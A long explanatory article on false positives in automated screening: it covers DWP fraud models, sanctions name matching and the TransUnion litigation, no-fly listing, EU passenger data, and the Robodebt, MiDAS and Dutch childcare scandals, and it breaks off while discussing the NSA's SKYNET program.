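The Guardian reported in June 2024 that about two-thirds of the housing-benefit claims flagged as high-risk over three years by a system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were legitimate, and that more than 200,000 people had faced needless checks. These numbers measure the burden on claimants, but they don't show whether the system chose claims better than chance or better than experienced staff would have.

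DWP has published how another model compares with chance. This model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan that supports a new claimant until the first payment. DWP introduced the model in 2021, after fraudsters had made an estimated 100,000 false requests in 18 months. Employees review the requests it marks as high-risk, along with a random selection of low-risk ones, and decide whether to pay. Nobody tells them which requests are which or that a model made the referral. This is a good defence against automation bias, because reviewers cannot defer to a score they have not seen.

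The model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample does, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). DWP made up the sample from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It presumably took the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. If it had taken equal numbers from each group, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk group's, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

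With a ratio of 2.9, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. If 1 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 3 percent of the flags would be correct, and if 20 percent were, 58 percent would be. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for up to £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or 7.5 percent. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of the flags would be correct. This figure is rough because DWP's estimate measures money rather than requests and covers the fraud that remains after its checks. A flag also counts as correct whenever the employee refused the request, even if the refusal was a mistake.

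Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025) that the model had led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and had directly saved less than £5 million. Schofield said DWP's wider controls had prevented much larger losses. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department would not say whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

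The fairness assessment compares how often the model referred different groups and how often those referrals were correct. A figure of 2 means a group's rate was twice that of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
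| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a result good if both figures point in the same direction, so it was satisfied with the result for couples. That test is too easy to pass, because the model referred couples almost as often as single people, but those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals, so the model is acceptable if fairness is judged by the false discovery rate, but it fails by Amsterdam's measure because non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred.

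DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". In August 2026 the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, IMA (2026), said DWP had convinced it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not rule out a disparity by nationality, since Smart Check did not use nationality either. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's questions about the others.

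Although the model seems to be a much weaker classifier than HMRC's travel data, it probably does less harm per mistake. Applicants who were flagged but then approved typically waited one extra day for their money, whereas eligible families in HMRC's scheme could wait weeks. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, withholds the model's scale of use, design and training data on the grounds that fraudsters could exploit them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people affected at about a million a year. All these figures predate an assessment of the model's effectiveness that DWP sent to MPs in July 2026.

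In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals had proved right. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests for payment to a reviewer, but the reply gave no figures. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November the department was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making every decision. The department is also considering whether to use the Home Office's travel records.

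## Sanctions and watchlist matching in alert figures, court records and surveys

Sanctions screening looks for people whom officials have already named. Hardly any customers are on the list, so the base rate is far lower than in benefit screening. But it can be much easier to check whether a flagged customer is the listed person. Adults' dates of birth span about 60 years, or 22,000 days, so an unrelated person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of sharing a listed person's date of birth. If both records are right, a matching date multiplies the odds that the customer is the listed person by roughly 22,000, and a different date almost rules the customer out.

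### How fuzzy matching works

Software that looked only for identical names would miss a listed person who changed one letter, and many others who weren't trying to avoid detection. Arabic and Hebrew scripts leave out many vowels, so people writing a name in Latin letters have to supply them and may spell it differently. People also change their names when they emigrate. *More than a Technical Problem*, an article by OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned people, gives the hypothetical example of a Mohammed Al-Fulan who goes by Mike Fuller elsewhere. Banks therefore use *fuzzy matching*, which scores how alike two names are.

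Before comparing names, the software converts them to lowercase and removes punctuation. It may also *transliterate* them, which means converting them from one script to another. Transliteration loses information, so some systems also consult lists of known variants. The example entry in OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* lists 23 spellings of Abd al-Karim in eight scripts.

Sanctions screening software then compares the names, most commonly by *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Suppose a customer is called Tarik Belmour and the list contains a Tariq Belmor, both invented. Replacing the k with a q and deleting the u turns the first name into the second, so the distance is 2. The longer name has 13 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 2/13,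 or about 85 percent.

*Jaro-Winkler* similarity counts the characters that appear in roughly the same place in both names. Here 11 characters match, which is 11/13 of the first name and 11/12 of the second, and all 11 are in the same order. The average of those three fractions (11/13, 11/12 and 11/11) is 92 percent. The method then adds a bonus for up to four shared letters at the start, which raises the score to 95 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, a bank would flag this customer if it used Jaro-Winkler but not if it used edit distance.

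*Phonetic codes* compare names by sound. Soundex, the best-known, keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and gives similar-sounding consonants the same number. Belmour and Belmor both become B456, so Soundex treats them as identical. It also matches Tarik with Tariq, but wrongly matches both with Torres, because all three become T620.

Long, common words can make different names look alike. OpenSanctions gives the example of "Sparkles Business Corporation" and "Sporks Business Corporation", which are 89 percent similar by edit distance. Its newer software treats "Business Corporation" as generic and gives more weight to the first word, which lowers the score to 50 percent.

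Finally, the bank combines the name score with other data. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024), a paper with an author at a South Korean bank, describes a common Dutch practice that gives the name 70 percent of the weight and the date and place of birth 15 percent each. The date and place count only if they match exactly.

| Customer | Name | Date of birth | Place of birth | Total |
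|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical name, born on another date in another place | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Tarik Belmour, with Tariq Belmor's date and place of birth | 59 | 15 | 15 | 89 |

The first customer is almost certainly a stranger, and the second almost certainly the listed man. A threshold of 70 flags both, 99 flags neither, and 80 flags only the second. Real cases are harder because the extra data are often missing. As OpenSanctions points out, a bank may have only a name and perhaps a country. It must still investigate a vague match.

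### Why banks accept so many false alerts

A bank that misses a match can be fined heavily or even lose its licence, while a false match takes up a few minutes of an employee's time. Much of the remaining harm from a false match falls on the customer, whose payment may be delayed or account refused. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* cites fines of €775 million for ING in 2018 and €480 million for ABN AMRO in 2021, although those were for broader failures to control money laundering and suspicious clients.

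An invented example shows how far this lowers the threshold under the cost formula. If a bank expects a missed match to cost it €10 million and a false alert to cost it €20, it should review any customer with more than a 0.0002 percent chance of being on the list. If the bank also counted €2,000 of harm to the customer, the threshold would rise only to 0.02 percent, or one chance in 5,000. This suggests that making banks pay for customers' losses would not by itself get rid of most false alerts. It would, however, give banks a stronger reason to settle an alert before they refuse anyone, since comparing two dates of birth costs very little.

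Better software does not remove the trade-off either. A prototype tested in the same paper used natural language processing to adjust the matching. It caught more sanctioned names but also produced more false alerts. The paper nevertheless recommends giving priority to reducing missed matches, and treats false alerts mainly as a source of inefficiency and human error.

### The claim that over 90 percent of alerts are false

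*Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* also states that false positives make up over 90 percent of all alerts, a figure that people in the industry often repeat. The paper gives the figure as background in its introduction. The nearest references, a 2019 publication by the consultancy PwC and a 2020 one by Goethals and Decraemere, follow the next sentence, which is about experts exploring AI as a remedy. The figure is therefore best read as common knowledge in the trade. Companies that sell screening software have a reason to repeat it.

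Even so, the figure is probably true and may be too low. If one customer in 100,000 were on a list, listed customers would have to be about 11,000 times as likely as others to trigger an alert for even 10 percent of alerts to be correct. A name alone rarely provides that much evidence, because many people share names. The chance of a coincidental match also grows with the length of the list and the number of customers.

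The firmest evidence about one product comes from the lawsuit against TransUnion. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), which the Supreme Court later reversed, the company changed its matching rule in about 2010 and cut its false positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. It still could not show that any alert it had sold was correct, although some may have been. Both statements can be true if 0.5 percent is the share of ordinary consumers who were flagged. In that case, every million people screened would produce about 5,000 false alerts and very few real ones, if any.

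### How TransUnion kept matching on names alone

TransUnion began selling the sanctions alerts in 2002. They were the only data it matched to people by name alone. For other sensitive entries in a credit report, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, it also required a match on at least one other detail, such as an address or date of birth. TransUnion believed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, did not apply to the alerts because an outside company, Accuity, stored the list and ran the search.

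Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion in 2005 after a sanctions alert held up her purchase of a car for hours. The alert matched Cortez, born in May 1944, to Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman on the sanctions list who was born in June 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $800,000, which the trial judge reduced to $150,000. In 2010 an appeals court rejected TransUnion's reading of the law and suggested checking dates of birth. That October, Treasury officials also warned the company that a product without rudimentary checks could harm innocent consumers.

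TransUnion responded by requiring first and last names to match exactly and by changing "match" to "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth. Exact matching would have kept Cortez from being flagged, because her surname differed from the listed woman's by one letter, but it would also miss a listed person whose name was spelled differently.

Sergio Ramirez's report, issued a few months later, contained the evidence that he was the wrong man. It gave his birth year as 1976 and listed the two sanctioned men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The car salesman had this in front of him but refused to check further. Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him his report had no alert. The copy they posted to him left the alert out. A separate letter the next day mentioned a potential match but did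 not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company, which removed the alert.

### Who could sue

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received the same kind of letter in the first seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which brought the total award down to about $40 million.

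In 2021 the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court. Plaintiffs there must show that they suffered a concrete harm, not only that a statute was violated. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could show this, because their harm resembled defamation. The majority rejected the argument that "potential match" was literally true, since being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same damage as being labelled a terrorist. The other 6,332 could not show concrete harm because their alerts had stayed in the company's files, which Justice Kavanaugh compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

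The plaintiffs replied that the count of 1,853 covered only seven of the 46 months at issue. They also argued that people usually request their credit report when they are about to borrow, so many of the 6,332 had probably had an alert sent to a lender at some other time. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but held that the plaintiffs should have proved it at trial. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the rest of the group faced enough risk to sue, since alerts on a quarter of the group had gone out within seven months. He also objected that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate procedures, which TransUnion had violated for all of them.

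The ruling reduced the damages for a bad matching rule. At the Ninth Circuit's amount per person, damages for 1,853 people would come to about $9 million, instead of $40 million for the whole class. TransUnion had used the same rule for everyone in the class, but whether it harmed someone, in the Court's sense, depended on whether that person happened to apply for credit. Someone who faces an imminent risk of harm can still ask a court to order a correction, but they first have to know that the alert exists.

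### Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list

Rahinah Ibrahim really was the person listed on the US government's no-fly list, so checking her date of birth would not have helped her. Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, arrived at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 to fly to a conference. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because of the listing. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), heard in the District Court for the Northern District of California, the government eventually conceded that she should not have been on the list.

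An FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round. The form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, and Courthouse News quotes its wording, with "NOT" in capitals. One of Ibrahim's expert witnesses, writing in Just Security, calls this design odd. The agent ticked the lists he wanted Ibrahim on, which nominated her for the lists he meant to keep her off. He learned of the mistake eight years later, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

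Officials took Ibrahim off the no-fly list at about the time of her arrest. Her troubles continued because the central Terrorist Screening Database supplied entries to other systems as well, including the State Department's visa system, a border inspection system and lists used by Canada and Australia. Correcting the central entry did not automatically delete the copies.

The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January 2005. It had a stack of similar cases with almost no damaging information. Officials had no time to ask each FBI agent why an investigation existed, so they treated the investigation itself as a sign that the person might be ineligible. One official guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa, and described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later". The decision seems to have rested on the FBI's interest in her rather than the wrongly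 ticked boxes, so she might have lost her visa even if the form had been correct.

Ibrahim asked for her records to be corrected in March 2005. A year later the Transportation Security Administration replied that it had modified records where a correction was warranted, but did not say whether hers had needed correcting. The complaints scheme that replaced this one also relied mainly on existing files. The unit that reviewed complaints did no fieldwork, though it could contact the agency that had nominated the person. In 2006 the government decided that Ibrahim did not meet its standard for listing, which was reasonable suspicion of a connection to terrorism. In 2009 a consular officer refused her another visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" beside the legal ground for refusal.

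Judge William Alsup ruled in January 2014, eight years after Ibrahim sued, that the government must find and correct every copy of the error and certify under oath that it had done so. He compared the entry to a bad credit report that never goes away. The judgment does not establish that the error caused the later visa refusals, and parts of it are blacked out. Alsup also rejected warning people before they are listed, because that would help real terrorists, so an innocent person can seek a remedy only after being harmed. The ruling was possible because the government admitted the mistake, and a person listed on secret evidence that the government still believes would have a much harder case. The dispute over Ibrahim's legal fees then went to the Ninth Circuit on another appeal, *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

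### Airline passengers in Europe

Airlines must send each EU country's passenger information unit the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the European Union, and of passengers on selected flights within it. Software compares the records with police databases to find known people. It can also compare them with preset criteria, such as unusual routes, to find people who behave like criminals. An official reviews each match before passing it to the police.

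*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. This figure is a projection based on 0.1 percent of 500 million passengers, not a count of actual flags. EU law does not require governments to report their false positive or false negative rates.

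In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the system but narrowed it. Governments may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they need a reason to choose particular routes or airports. Officials must check every match and may pass it on only if they reasonably suspect the person of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. The court also barred self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. One of its concerns was that passengers could not effectively challenge a decision that nobody could explain.

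The court's ban on self-learning systems may not be complete. Wernick and colleagues note that such a system might comply if people can understand it and intervene. The EU's later AI Act allows these systems in law enforcement under certain conditions, but it leaves fundamental rights intact, so the court's limits may still prevail.

Wernick and colleagues also object that the court relied on human review without considering the base rate. Suppose that the software flags 500 real suspects, an invented number, along with the 500,000 innocent passengers. The review would have to be 1,000 times as likely to pass a real suspect to the police as an innocent passenger for half of the people passed on to be real suspects. An official could do that for a name match by comparing dates of birth or passport numbers. It is hard to see what check could do the same for someone flagged for an unusual route,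 because many innocent people also take unusual routes and no document proves that a traveller is harmless.

### How many false alarms Finns would accept

Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023 to find out how many false alarms the public considers legitimate. Each respondent read about software that had screened 200 passengers. About half the sample read about air passengers and the rest about sea passengers. The software had flagged between 1 and 30 innocent people and between 0 and 4 real criminals, both numbers randomly chosen. Respondents then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even with more false alarms, or innocent people's privacy, even with fewer alerts about criminals.

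The researchers treated each answer as a limit. If someone saw 10 false alarms and chose security, the acceptable number for that person lay between 10 and 200. If they chose privacy, it lay below 10. A regression combined these ranges into an estimate for each group:

| Acceptable false alarms per 200 passengers | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 22.9 (11.4%) | 29.4 (14.7%) | 25.8 (12.9%) |
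| Sea travel | 19.4 (9.7%) | 24.9 (12.5%) | 22.1 (11.1%) |

At a rate of 12.9 percent, about 64 million of 500 million air passengers would be wrongly flagged each year. The respondents probably did not mean to endorse that. They saw 200 passengers and were asked which value they put first, so someone who always favours security would have given the same answer whatever the numbers. Nobody saw more than 30 false alarms, so estimates close to 30 depend heavily on the statistical model.

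The scenario also assumed the best possible case, in which officers would clear every innocent person. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and only about 2 percent of the sample said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to take account of privacy harms to others.

The number of criminals the software found had no detectable effect on respondents' tolerance of false alarms, which was about the same whether they read that it had found four or none.

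## Official inquiries into mass false accusations of benefit fraud

The Finnish survey assumed that an officer would clear every innocent passenger. In benefit systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, people had to prove their own innocence, and many couldn't. Later inquiries and lawsuits produced internal records and sworn evidence. Unlike error rates alone, these show what officials knew and why the accusations continued.

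### How income averaging created debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. Entitlement depended on income each fortnight, but employers often reported one total for the year. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered, a method known as *income averaging*.

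Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year, and the software averages this to 500 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights. She seems to have hidden 500 dollars in every fortnight of her claim. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the software calculates an overpayment of 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in total. The department could then add a 10 percent penalty.

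Averaging income is reliable only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the robodebt inquiry, found that almost no recipients who earned income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

The department had compared the same records for years, but before Robodebt, staff reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details if the recipient could not settle the matter. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from its first three financial years alone. The Royal Commission into Robodebt describes the change in an overview chapter reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients now had to account for earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told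 them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the software would average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had used the online system.

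### What Australian officials knew

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft Cabinet proposal said no new legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

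The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in early 2017, after press reports of wrong debts and a suicide. Social Services gave him a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said the scheme had since changed to let people correct the tax data. In fact, the plan had always included that step. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

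Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department complied in each case but did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's income. In August 2018 a law firm also advised in draft that the practice was unlawful, and the government never had the advice finalised. The scheme ended in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

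It took longer to settle whether officials had knowingly broken the law. Justice Murphy, who approved a first settlement with the victims in 2021, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021). The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice seemed to have changed.

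The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The commission concluded that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

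### Numbers and redress in Australia

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement. The New Daily's figure of 648,000 is the number of people in the class action. That number is probably larger because the class also included people who had received a letter but whose debts, if any, were not based on averaging.

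When officials recalculated the debts from better evidence, they found that some of the 433,000 people owed as much as the government had taken from them, or more. That figure counts everyone against whom the government used an unlawful method, so it isn't a false discovery rate like the one for HMRC.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million. In 2024 two victims used the Royal Commission's documents to challenge that settlement, and in June 2026 the court replaced it with one worth up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation. Most people who paid an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least what they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which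 can award up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

By March 2026 about 116,000 people had registered, and Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, later reported about 125,000. Both figures are less than a third of the 433,000. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

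### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used its MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud, whereas Robodebt mostly involved accusations of debt. The agency paid $47 million for MiDAS and laid off a third of its staff, including almost all its fraud investigators, according to Gilman. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched six years of claims, so many of these claimants had long since stopped checking their accounts. If they did not reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

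MiDAS also averaged a quarter's wages over every week of the quarter, so a person who had worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to be claiming benefits while employed. In one batch of cases that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed, averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

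The well-known figure of 93 percent comes from an early stage of that review, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, August 2017) gives the final results.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud finding overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone, first results | 22,427 | 93% |
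| Part of a later batch of 28,000, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer alone, final results | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred by the computer to an investigator, final results | 22,589 | 44% |

The final results cover 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. They imply that the agency overturned about 44,000 of these, or 70 percent. Appeals had already resolved another 4,955 cases. The agency counted 49,910 people in all, fewer than the number of cases because some people had more than one. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives an earlier count of 53,633 cases. Gilman's figure of more than 40,000 people is close to the number of cases that the computer decided alone.

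Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, which means some reversals show only that the agency could not prove its case. Even so, an honest overpayment did not justify a fraud penalty.

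The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's best defence concerns Grant Bauserman, who led a lawsuit against it. His former employer had reported paying him $256,299 in one quarter and $36,963 in the next, while he was claiming benefits, which gave the agency good reason to question his claim. In December 2014 the agency found that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time. The agency's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Application for Leave to Appeal* (2021) accepts that he had fully explained the payments by 17 March 2015, but the agency still took his tax refund in June. On 30 September, three weeks after he sued, it accepted that the money was a bonus that did not affect his eligibility, and it later repaid him.

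In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages if they proved that the state had taken their property without due process. The agency had argued that claimants could already appeal its decisions and that only the legislature could give them a right to damages. Two of the dissenters agreed that the right to damages was a matter for the legislature. The third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case.

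The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and Bauserman's case ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement. Gilman lists two other settlements, including one in which two contractors paid a total of $180,000. The other, worth $55 million, was for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over, and it still needed final approval in April 2025.

### The Dutch recovery rule

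The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. In 2013 it began using a model to choose which claims to check, and the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to be flagged for fraud. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

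Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but a separate rule determined how much a family had to repay. Parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family spent €12,000 on childcare and received €10,000 towards it, but could document only €11,500. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €420, while the all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €10,000.

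The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019. In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee therefore blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

Officials accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, according to Gilman. The state took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care, though that number does not show how many placements the debts caused. The government has promised victims up to €30,000, but Gilman reported in 2026 that payments had been delayed.

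A later parliamentary inquiry criticised officials for assuming that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. Anyone who believes this will think a particular parent is probably guilty before seeing any evidence, because the prior odds of guilt are 4 to 1. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative and leaves those odds unchanged. If the true share of fraudsters were 5 percent, the same flag would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

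### Silence as evidence

In all three systems the accused had to disprove the accusation. Australian officials defended this by saying that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. People usually know more about their own work than an agency does, so there is good reason to ask them, but failing to answer doesn't prove that they are guilty.

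Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to be silent than innocent ones. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many of the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and moving house is unrelated to owing money. If 60 percent of debtors and 60 percent of non-debtors fail to reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agency has learned nothing about who owes money. Innocent people may be less likely to reply, since they have no reason to expect a letter.

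Those who did reply often could not tell what they had to disprove. Australian debt notices did not explain the calculation, Michigan's did not give the facts behind the finding, and Dutch parents could not find out which documents were missing. All three governments allowed appeals, but they could collect money from people who had not yet had a proper hearing. Australia deducted it from current benefits and tax refunds, and Michigan seized tax refunds and wages.

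### Ignored warnings

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | Risk model in 2013 |
| Early warning | Legal advice in 2014 | Judges' criticism by 2014 | National Ombudsman's report in 2017 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019, for the recovery rule |
| Compensation | Due to finish in 2028 | Main settlement in 2024 | Delayed as of 2026 |

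Michigan stopped soonest, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. But its officials should have known about faulty data in MiDAS more than a year earlier, according to records described by Government Technology. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One administrative judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites reporting that agency managers complained about such judges to a senior official, who pressured the judges. When the state's auditors criticised MiDAS in 2016, the agency said it generally agreed.

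Appeals failed to stop the errors partly because so few people appealed. In Michigan, people did not appeal about 93 percent of the fraud findings, so an agency that corrected only the cases it lost could leave almost all of its errors in place. In Australia, the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's success did not help others challenge their debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the important first-level decisions. It also recommended that departments release the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for experts to examine, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit them.

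### Software, law and policy

Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But most of the harm came from averaging, which did not require software. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran the scheme by hand and raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond. Software let the department apply the bad rule to many more people. By late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had once reviewed about that many files in a year. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and they never fully materialised, partly because the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

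If investigators had handled the 40,195 cases that Michigan's computer decided alone, with the same 44 percent reversal rate as in their own cases, the agency would have made roughly 16,500 fewer wrong findings. That is a little over a third of all the findings it overturned. The estimate assumes that the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, which they may not have been. Investigators would still have made about 27,600 wrong findings, including those they actually made. State law set the fourfold penalty, and MiDAS only determined how many people faced it.

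In the Netherlands, the model's use of nationality affected which families suffered. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a family that could not account for €500 would still have lost the whole year's allowance. A proportionate recovery rule would have protected that family even with the same model.

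## Military targeting in testimony, leaked documents and strike investigations

No army publishes the precision of its targeting software. Outsiders rely on leaked documents, anonymous officers and inquiries that governments have not released, so the figures are much less certain than those for HMRC or MiDAS. Appeals by families wrongly accused of fraud eventually build up a public record, but people killed by mistake cannot appeal, and the army responsible usually holds most of the evidence.

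### Searching phone records for couriers

In May 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about SKYNET, a program that searched phone records from Pakistan for people whose calls and travel resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. The slides describe records of about 55 million phone users. Analysts had only seven known couriers to learn from, and they compared them with a random sample of 100,000 other users.

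According to the slides, the false positive rate was 0.18 percent at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. A refined version of the classifier reduced the rate to 0.008 percent. The table applies both rates to all 55 million users and assumes, for illustration, that 1,000 of them were couriers.

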